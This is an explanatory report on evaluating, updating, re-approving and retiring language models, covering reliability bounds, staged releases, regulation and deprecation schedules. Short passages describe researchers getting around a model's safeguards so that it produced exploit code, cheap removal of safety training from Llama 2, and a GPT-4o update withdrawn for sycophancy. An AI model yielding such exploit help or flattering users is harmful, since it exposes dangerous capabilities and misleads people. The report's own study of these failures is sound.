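The 3/n bound assumes that every failure is noticed and recorded. That is reasonable for a reactor's protection system, which should shut the reactor down in every simulated emergency, so testers can tell when it fails. It is rarely true of a language model, whose users may believe a wrong answer or not bother to report it. If users notice and report only a share d of serious failures, the bound rises to 3/(dn). If they report one in ten, 30,000 uses with no reported serious failures give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the true rate. A test of 3,000 accurately graded cases with no serious failures would give the same bound.

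In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the judge of failures were trustworthy. A developer that tests a model on a million prompts and uses a language model to judge the answers faces the same doubt.

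The value of a track record also depends on how people record failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log that only counts failures doesn't distinguish needless braking from missed dangers. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously. They describe a better log that stores the software version, inputs and driving conditions for every decision, so that assessors can judge each one by a rule they set in advance. An operator of a language model could likewise record needless refusals separately from harmful answers.

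Some decisions also make it hard to tell whether they were needed. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Assessors have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and Salako and Muhammad warn that such simulations may be inconclusive.

### Uses that are too alike

Thirty thousand uses are weaker evidence if they resemble one another. If 300 customers each run nearly the same request 100 times, the record is closer to 300 independent uses, with an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100. Failures can also cluster, because someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards may publish it for others to use.

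*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if assessors doubt that test runs are independent, further clean runs can eventually lower their confidence in a bound on the failure rate, unless they think the software may have no faults at all. One explanation is that a very long clean run starts to suggest that successes come in streaks. Operators can reduce the problem by counting distinct customers and types of request as well as total uses.

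### How drift erodes a record

Bishop and Povyakalo show how quickly a track record loses its value when use changes. In their example, a system has passed 3,000 tests across five types of request, which puts an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Only six of those tests were of the rarest type, which makes up 0.2% of use. If that type grows to 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 4 in 100, even though the system hasn't changed or failed.

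Six clean tests rule out only failure rates above 39% for that type of request, which gives a bound of 4% (39% of 10.2%). Adding 300 tests of the rare type would lower the bound to about 2 in 1,000, and adding 300 tests of every type would restore the original bound.

Data drift can weaken the evidence that a model is safe without making any of its answers worse. An operator can often repair that evidence with targeted tests instead of replacing the model, but needs a detailed log to know how many past uses there were of each type. The evidence is harder to repair after concept drift. If the correct dose of a drug has changed, every old answer that gave the former dose is recorded as a success but would be a failure today.

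### How far an old record supports a new version

Engineers call a safety claim based on past operation "proven in use". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts such claims only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, but they admit it is hard to say how much a change reduces the value of the old evidence.

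Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why a program's track record is hard to apply to its next version. Nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and a bad fix can do unlimited harm. The problem is at least as great for neural networks, since retraining can change every weight at once.

The old record is most useful when the operator adds something to a model without altering it. Salako and colleagues give the example of an independent safety monitor added to an existing system. The new system can fail dangerously only where the old one would have, so it should be no less safe. The same holds for a filter added to a frozen language model, apart from any needless refusals it causes. Updating the safeguards therefore preserves much more of the track record than retraining does.

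*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much the old version's record can add to confidence in the new one. Let φ be the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one is. Before anyone has used the new version, the guaranteed confidence that it meets its target approaches φ as the old version's clean record grows without limit. If φ is 95%, only use of the new version can raise the guaranteed confidence above 95%, no matter how much experience there is with the old one.

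For a retrained language model, φ may be low. In the comparison of nine model updates described earlier, the rate of rule-breaking rose in four. Taken at face value, those figures give a φ of five in nine, or 56%, and the old model's record would then be very weak evidence about its successor.

This result depends on the condition "however good the old one is". If we assume only that the new version is probably no worse, a better record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In one example by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, confidence in the new vehicle began to fall once the old one had handled about 500 million demands without failure. Such a record suggests that the old version is exceptionally good, which makes it harder for the new one to match.

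*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that being certain a new version is better doesn't justify treating the old version's record as a cautious starting point. Suppose an old program was equally likely to fail once in 10 uses or once in 100,000. After 100 clean tests, an assessor could be nearly sure it was the good kind. Now suppose the new program is certainly better, with the bad kind failing only once in 1,000 uses. After 100 clean tests, there is still a 48% chance that it is the bad kind, because the improvement has made the fault harder to find.

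### Building a record for the successor

An operator can start with a shadow run, sending a copy of each live request to the successor and storing its answers without showing them to anyone. This tests the successor on real requests, including odd ones that no tester would think of, without putting users at risk. Running both models takes roughly twice as much computing as running one.

A shadow run can't show how people react to the new model. In a conversation, the user replies to the old model's answers, so the run never tests how the new model handles replies to its own. For agents, the operator has to simulate every action the new model takes, or the new model would send the same email or payment a second time.

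With the stored answers, reviewers can compare the two versions case by case. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, one version was right and the other wrong on 100. Reviewers who check every prompt where the versions disagree will find all 30 errors the update introduced, but they will miss any error that both versions make in the same way. A program can pick out the disagreements between two versions of a fraud model, but two language models word almost every answer differently, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

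The next stage is a canary release, in which a small share of users get the successor. Assigning people at random and comparing them with users of the old model over the same days keeps a news event or holiday from distorting the result. If a service has a million uses a day and sends 1% to the successor, a fault that affects one use in 10,000 will probably appear within three days. If staff notice only one failure in ten, finding the fault may take a month.

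Some harms, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, build up slowly in each person, so adding more users can't reveal them sooner. A canary release also depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 GPT-4o update looked favourable, but the company rolled the update back days after launch because it was too sycophantic.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast a release can safely grow, using a fleet of self-driving vehicles as their example. The answer depends on how confident the operator was beforehand that the system had no dangerous fault. The table shows how much more the system can be used, as a multiple of its use so far without failure, while the operator stays 95% confident that nothing will go wrong.

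| Confidence before release | Further operation allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times |
| 72% | 0.5 times |
| 82% | 1 time |
| 92% | 5 times |
| 95% | 100 times |

A full launch reaches a hundred times as many users as a canary release to 1% of them. If both last the same length of time, the operator can be 95% confident that the full launch will pass without a mishap only if they were already about 95% confident before the canary release began. A short trial on 1% of users therefore can't justify a full launch by itself.

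The allowance also runs out in fewer days when the number of users is growing. With 92% initial confidence and a constant number of users, ten clean days support another 50 days. If the number of users grows steadily from zero, ten clean days support about 14 or 15 more. If it doubles every day, a clean record supports fewer than three more days, however long the release has been running.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a language model. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could be very confident that a complex machine learning system has no dangerous faults. They suggest using confidence in a very low failure rate instead, which works for short periods. Their method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A developer that adjusts the successor between stages has to start counting again, unless it can show that the adjustment did not make the model less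 safe.

Before a release begins, the operator should set the limits that would stop it, because once it is under way there will be pressure to explain failures away. Suppose the target is one serious failure in 10,000 uses. A successor that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of at least one failure in its first 1,000 uses but only a 0.5% chance of two or more. Pausing after one failure and stopping after two would be a reasonable rule. A single failure that could kill someone should be enough to stop the release. If staff check a failure rate every day, they need a method that allows for repeated checks, such as the confidence sequences described earlier.

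Stopping a release helps only if the old version is ready to take over. Engineers have to keep it running or quick to restart, and check that it can read any records or notes the new version has written. Rolling back can't undo a payment or a harmful answer, but if complaints stop when the old version returns, the update was probably the cause.

### Training a successor to keep the old one's correct answers

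Developers can also try to prevent negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Earlier methods include averaging the predictions of several models and blending the old and new weights. Some require the operator to run both models, which takes a lot of compute when they are large.

*MUSCLE* avoids that drawback. It applies to the common case where a company trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to fit a general model to a task such as summarising conversations. When a new general model comes out, the company has to train a new adapter. MUSCLE then trains that adapter further, one token at a time, pulling it towards the new model's predictions where it already predicts the correct token and towards the old model's where it doesn't.

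The researchers tested this on small open-weight models. Replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. MUSCLE cut that share to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The higher accuracy presumably explains some of the reduction, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to miss questions the old model got right.

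MUSCLE works less well when the versions differ greatly. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two of Microsoft's small models, it removed only 2% of the negative flips on school mathematics problems and lowered accuracy from 30% to 27%. Phi 1 had solved just 3% of the problems, so the newer model could learn little from it. On the language test, MUSCLE slightly increased negative flips in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2.

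None of these tests measured safety. The researchers warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases, and it might also pass on unsafe behavior. The resulting model is also new and has no track record. Compatibility training may reduce the number of surprises in a staged release, but the staged release is still necessary.

### Users who have learned the old model's habits

The knowledge built up about an old model includes its users' sense of when to trust it, which an update can make wrong. *MUSCLE* cites 2019 work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues on these mental models of AI systems.

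Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, all of them blurred. The radiologists have learned to check blurred scans themselves, so they catch every error. A new version gets only 60 wrong, but 30 of those are sharp scans. If the radiologists keep checking only the blurred scans, they will miss 30 errors, even though the new version is more accurate.

Even a change from one wrong answer to another can cause trouble, because users may have found ways to work around the old mistake. *MUSCLE* therefore also counts cases in which the new version is wrong in a different way from the old one. On the language test, its method reduced such cases for the Llama and Vicuna updates but had little effect for the Phi ones. The paper did not test how the changes affected people, so the harm to users is plausible but unmeasured.

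An operator can reduce the disruption by showing users examples of what has changed, especially tasks the old version handled well but the new one does not. In the scan example, the radiologists should also check a random sample of sharp scans for the first few weeks, until they have learned where the new version goes wrong.

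## When a changed model needs new approval, and who can order one withdrawn

In regulated fields, others besides the operator have to accept an updated model. If a regulator approved the old version, somebody has to decide whether that approval still covers the changed model. If it does, the maker can release the update at once; otherwise, the approval process starts again.

No objective point exists at which an altered model becomes a different one, according to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose parts were all replaced. Moving a model to new hardware may leave its behaviour unchanged, while a short round of fine-tuning can remove its refusals. Regulators therefore have to choose what to measure,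 and different regulators have chosen different measures.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device in the version its maker submitted. For most devices, the maker must submit a new application if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even for the better. A company that retrains a stroke detector to catch more strokes may have to apply again each time, and may retrain rarely or never as a result.

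A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The maker describes future updates in its first application, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. As Ropes & Gray (2024) explain, the maker can then carry out those updates without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, which Vecchione outlines in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

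1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from two more brands of scanner.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol limits the risks.

Suppose the FDA has authorised a stroke detector that catches 90% of strokes and correctly clears 85% of healthy patients. Its plan allows the maker to release a retrained version if it does at least as well on both measures when tested on scans held back from training. If a retrained version catches 93% of strokes but clears only 83% of healthy patients, the maker can't release it under the plan. It has to improve the update, keep the old version or file a new application.

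The plan works only for changes the maker can foresee. New scanners are easy to predict, but nobody could have written a plan in 2019 for what COVID-19 did to sepsis alerts. The device must also keep its intended use, so the maker can't use the plan to turn a stroke detector into a tumour detector.

There is little public evidence on how well these plans work. Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, was an early example, authorised by the FDA with such a plan in February 2020. The authorisation doesn't show how often the maker used the plan, or whether the updated versions did as well in hospitals as in the maker's tests. Makers could answer both questions by publishing each update with its test results and later performance.

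### Banks

From 2011, American bank supervisors used a letter known as SR 11-7 that called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes, which means having qualified people check that the model works as intended. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced that letter on April 17, 2026.

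The new guidance still describes monitoring as good practice. A bank should check whether a model performs as expected when the bank's products, clients or markets change, and compare the model's outputs with what happened. If the errors stay above the bank's own limits, the bank may need to correct the outputs by hand, adjust the model or rebuild it. The guidance sets no error rate at which a bank must withdraw a model.

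It sets no interval for revalidation either. How often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and how much it changes. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using a model earlier if it limits that use or watches the results more closely.

All of this is advice, and the Federal Reserve states that ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agents, whose providers replace them every few months. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models. Until the agencies issue something more specific, a bank that swaps the language model behind its complaints service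 has only general risk management principles to follow.

A bank no longer has to pay for a yearly review of a model that hardly matters. But with a fixed date, somebody also has to look at models that seem to be working, where staleness can go unnoticed. A bank that drops the yearly review should at least keep an automatic check on every model whose errors could harm customers.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

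The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task. It puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of computer arithmetic.

Whether a changed model counts as new depends largely on who changed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's large pretraining run and everything its developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, as the same model. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic would probably have counted as the same model, because the known causes were in post-training. The developer must still keep the model's documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk,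 assess it continuously.

If another company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if it causes a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses the computing spent on the modification:

computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original training

If a company can't find out or estimate how many operations were used to train the original model, its limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer who knows that can use 3 × 10²⁵ to modify the model before becoming a provider. If the developer keeps the figure secret and the customer can't estimate it, the limit drops to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a ninth as many.

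Even so, almost nobody will reach the threshold. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so a company that retrains all the weights would need about a third as much text as the developer used, or 5 trillion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. But a company could remove a model's safety training and stay well below the threshold, because doing so takes very little computation, as Gade and colleagues showed with Llama 2.

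The Commission admits that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it mainly forward-looking. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that a modification using less computing had significantly raised a model's systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the computing used for the original model, so most will treat that figure as the rule. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

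Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour instead, by comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to the same questions. Comparing answers would pick up the negative flips described earlier. It requires extensive testing, so they also propose finding simpler measures, such as the amount of fine-tuning, and running experiments to see how well these predict changes in behaviour. They leave policymakers to decide how much change is too much.

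The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out in more detail when a developer must revisit its safety evidence. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the law. Those that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a systemic-risk model's dangers acceptable. They must update the report if that explanation no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have made the model more capable, a serious incident has occurred, or the old tests have proved unreliable. If a developer's own change makes the update necessary, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Companies must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

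New attack methods can therefore require a developer to revisit the safety report on a model whose weights have not changed. The weakness, as with the labs' own re-testing rules, is that the developer has to notice the problem.

The AI Act has another set of rules for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and some medical devices. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start don't count, which resembles the FDA's approach. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently predict how further training will change a complex model, so the reliability of a plan depends on the tests run after each update.

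### Five changes compared

The table applies these rules to five common changes. The last two columns cover the EU's rules for general-purpose models, first when the original developer makes the change and then when another company does. Compression here means storing the weights less precisely so the model costs less to run.

| Change | US medical device | Large US bank | EU, original developer | EU, another company |
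|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | New application if safety, effectiveness or intended use could change significantly | Outside the guidance if the model is generative | Same model | No provider duties for the model |
| Compression | Same test, unless a plan covers it | Bank decides how much to revalidate | Same model | Provider duties very unlikely |
| Small safety fix | Same test, unless a plan covers it | Bank decides, and can act before validation if urgent | Same model | Provider duties very unlikely |
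| Retraining on new data | No new application if a plan covers it, otherwise probably one | Revalidation in proportion to the change and the model's importance | Same model, unless pretraining starts again | Provider duties above a third of the original computing |
| New base model | Almost certainly a new application | Validation, normally before use, unless the model is generative | New model with a new set of duties | The base model's developer remains its provider |

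The developer of a systemic-risk model must still do the safety work when a changed version counts as the same model. Any of the changes could require an updated Model Report if it undermines the earlier case for accepting the risks.

New instructions are the smallest technical change to a model, but they can have the largest legal effect. Suppose a company uses a language model to find discriminatory wording in job advertisements, then tells it to rank applicants instead. The weights are the same, and the company has used no computing for training. But according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance doesn't treat the first use as high-risk, while it does treat a ranking tool as high-risk if its scores mainly decide which applicants get through. In that case, the company would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems once they apply.

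The rules differ most on small safety fixes. In the EU, the original developer can make one without the result counting as a new model. An American device maker may need to file a new application because the fix is meant to improve safety, unless its plan already covered the fault.

### Who can order a model offline

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *Article 93* of the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

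The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, which must be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on such talks and expects to use formal powers when voluntary compliance fails.

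The United States has no comparable law, but its government was the first of the two to force a leading company's models offline. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

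The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government feared that people could reach the dangerous abilities the safeguards were supposed to block. Commerce cited both its power to control technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence.

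Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In effect, Anthropic was arguing that the bypass added no additional risk. That addresses what the Amazon report demonstrated, but not whether the same method could have unlocked more. On that question, Anthropic says its review found no sign of abilities unique to Mythos.

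The order's legal basis is also in dispute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. The military-intelligence rule concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

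The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* links the lack of an explanation to speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, since the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk.

On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile updated its safeguards, without needing a different model, by training a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and the company passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

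On the evidence now public, withdrawing both models from every user was out of proportion to the fault. Nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which is another reason for the government to publish its own. There is still a case for acting as the government did, because officials had to decide before anyone had finished checking. If the bypass had exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5, attackers would have had access throughout a month of hearings. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and rests on technical facts.

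The order applied to models that were three days old and had almost no track record. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers who had kept one running could switch back to it. The other customers got none of the notice that comes with a commercial retirement.

### How strict re-approval should be

Strict re-approval can keep a stale model in service, and lax re-approval can let in an update that nobody has tested properly. Both harms can go into one rough comparison. Let b be the harm a stale model does each month that an update would prevent, and m the number of months a review takes. As in the retraining formula, h and H are the chance and cost of a harmful regression. Let v be the share of such regressions that the review would catch. The review is worth its delay if

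v × h × H > m × b

Suppose a hospital's stale sepsis model misses four more cases a month than an updated one would. A three-month review of the update would then lead to 12 extra missed cases. If the update has a 10% chance of a fault that would cause 60 missed cases, even a perfect review would prevent only six on average, so the hospital should update without it. A one-month review that caught 80% of such faults would be worth the wait, because it would prevent an average of 4.8 missed cases while the delay caused four.

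This is the best argument for having the regulator and the maker agree on the tests in advance, as they do under the FDA's plans. The regulator does the slow work before the model goes stale, and the maker only has to run the tests when an update is ready. The tests should compare each update with the version that the regulator approved. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the model ten points worse without breaking the rule. The maker should also test both versions on recent cases, because the data from the original approval can't show whether the approved model has gone stale.

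The EU's timetable for high-risk systems gives suppliers a reason not to update old ones. According to Mayer Brown, the rules for uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for safety components in products on August 2, 2028. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The supplier of an old hiring tool can therefore avoid the cost of compliance by leaving it alone, even if it has gone stale. Exempting old systems for a few years instead of indefinitely would weaken that incentive.

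Urgent safety fixes need a faster route to approval than other updates. The American bank guidance lets a bank use a model before full validation if the bank limits its use and monitors it closely. A regulator could allow an urgent fix on the same terms and require the full tests within, say, 30 days. Without that deadline, makers could label ordinary updates as urgent and never finish testing them.

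## Retiring a model

The government order against Fable 5 was exceptional. The company that runs a language model usually chooses when to retire it. Businesses that rent the model then lose access to it, even if the model still does its job, whereas a bank that built its own fraud model can keep using it for as long as it likes.

### From active to retired

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI has three stages: active, deprecated and shutdown. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and many others through its Azure cloud service, normally closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and retires it at 18 months. Google's *Gemini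 deprecations* defines deprecation as the announcement that support has ended and a shutdown is near.

| Provider | Minimum notice | After the final date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
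| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models, 30 days for previews | Standard customers move to a successor unless they opt out |
| Google | Varies by model | Requests often go to a successor |

OpenAI may give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, and Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement.

The next table gives the service lives of some recent models, measured from their release, or from the date in the version's name, to their shutdown. The Google dates come from Google and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

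| Model | Service life | Last day | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 22 months | January 5, 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | August 5, 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | 16 months | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 months | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 29 months | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |
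| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 months | December 1, 2026 | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks | October 8, 2026 | Same day in the public log |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 weeks | December 15, 2026 | 14 days |

Anthropic now gives less notice before it retires a model. It gave customers about six months for Opus 3, but 60 to 62 days for each of the five retirements it announced in 2026.

The notice period limits how much a customer can learn about the successor. If a customer sends the new model copies of 50 requests a day, it will have tested 3,000 requests after 60 days. If none of them leads to a serious failure, the 3/n bound puts the serious failure rate below 1 in 1,000. In the 14 days that Google allowed for Gemini 4 Argon, the customer could test only 700 requests, and the bound would be about 1 in 230. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement, because a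 better model may appear in the meantime.

Providers also differ in how they handle requests from customers who miss the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI let the requests fail, which breaks the customer's product but makes the problem obvious. Google and Microsoft can redirect the requests, which can keep the product running, but on a model that the customer may never have tested. Redirection can still disrupt the product. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has different prices and no longer accepts some of the old settings. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved regional customers to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered on that type of service, so customers who had to keep their data in one region could not try it there first.

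Redirecting requests to a newer model suits a tool that drafts marketing emails. For a hospital whose approval covers only one version, an error message is safer than an untested substitute. Microsoft has the best of the four arrangements, letting its standard customers choose an early upgrade, an upgrade at retirement or no upgrade.

In its latest large retirement, OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would leave the API on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's own terms call for six for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason. The last weeks of the notice period also include Christmas and New Year.

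Developers objected that they had not received the required notice, and one asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaved the same way. The suggested successor to all four models, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token. But by default it reasons before answering, which Digital Matters warns can raise the total cost, slow answers and break older plugin code. The developers' complaint is reasonable because they had planned around a promise of six months' notice, although three months is still longer than Anthropic's minimum.

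### Whether staleness explains these retirements

Retirement dates mostly don't depend on how the world has changed since a model's release, which suggests that providers usually retire models for reasons other than staleness. Microsoft normally fixes a model's retirement date at launch, when nobody can know how quickly it will go stale. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, too soon for much to have changed.

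Several services offer the same version of GPT-4.1, but with different retirement dates. Microsoft scheduled its retirement on Azure for October 14, 2026, and OpenAI will withdraw it three months later. On Azure's separate service for the US government, Microsoft plans to keep it until October 14, 2027. The model's knowledge is equally old on all three services, so staleness can't explain why the dates differ by as much as a year.

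Anthropic has also retired one model while keeping another of about the same age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have version dates two days apart, in September and October 2025, but Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026 and still lists Haiku 4.5 as active.

The reasons providers give for withdrawing models are cost, capacity, low use and simplicity. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduce their lists of retirements by mentioning the launch of "safer and more capable models", but the launch of a better model is not in itself a reason to remove an older one, since a customer could keep using the older model at no loss to anyone else.

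Cost and low use are really one reason. A provider has to keep some chips ready for each model and keep the model compatible with its changing systems, however few people use it. If this fixed cost is F a month, each request costs v in computing, and customers make n requests, then

cost per request = F/n + v

If F is $50,000 a month, it adds half a cent to each request when the model gets 10 million requests a month, and $5 when it gets 10,000. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic now lists 18 models as active or deprecated and has retired 20 others since 2024. By that rule, continuing to serve the retired models would about double the cost.

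No provider has published figures that would let outsiders check this, and prices are a poor substitute. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* found that GPT-4o cost customers more than the newer GPT-5.1 for input and the same for output. The higher input price gave customers a reason to leave GPT-4o, but it may also have meant that OpenAI earned more from those who stayed.

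The evidence for a shortage of capacity is better. On September 18, 2026, Google restricted its three Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already been using them, to "maintain sufficient capacity". It said the models were not deprecated and would stay "until further notice". Six weeks later it deprecated two of them, and on December 1 it began redirecting their users. Google would have had little reason to turn new customers away first if it had chips to spare.

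Low use is harder to accept at face value as a reason to retire a model, because the provider can partly cause the decline. Use of an old model will fall if the provider recommends a newer one and stops accepting new customers for the old one, as Microsoft does after 12 months. OpenAI cited "declining usage" when it deprecated a group of older models in September 2025, but gave no numbers.

OpenAI gave different reasons for the models it deprecated in April 2026, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. But it could make choosing easier without retiring models, by showing new customers a shorter list and letting existing customers keep the models they use.

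Staleness may still contribute indirectly. Customers may leave a model because its knowledge is old, and low use then makes it expensive to keep. Its safety evidence may also be out of date. Neither effect appears in the stated reasons.

### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had come to depend on the old model for conversation as well as work. The programmer Simon Willison relayed another commentator's point that the change was ethically complicated. OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT more careful with personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, but people who already relied on GPT-4o for such advice could suffer from losing it without warning.

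OpenAI reversed its decision within days and restored GPT-4o for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o." In a post about the model's later retirement, the company explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026).

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports that when providers changed models in the past, people argued mainly about performance or price, but in this protest many described losing a trusted partner or companion. Anthropic had such users too. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that less than two weeks before GPT-5's launch, mourners in San Francisco held a funeral for the Claude 3 Sonnet model.

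The most detailed count comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the #keep4o protest. In 402 posts (27%), the writer expressed a personal bond with the model. In 93 of those (6% of all posts), the writer also depended on it for practical tasks. One person described the model as a partner in a creative business. Many others objected mainly to losing the choice of model.

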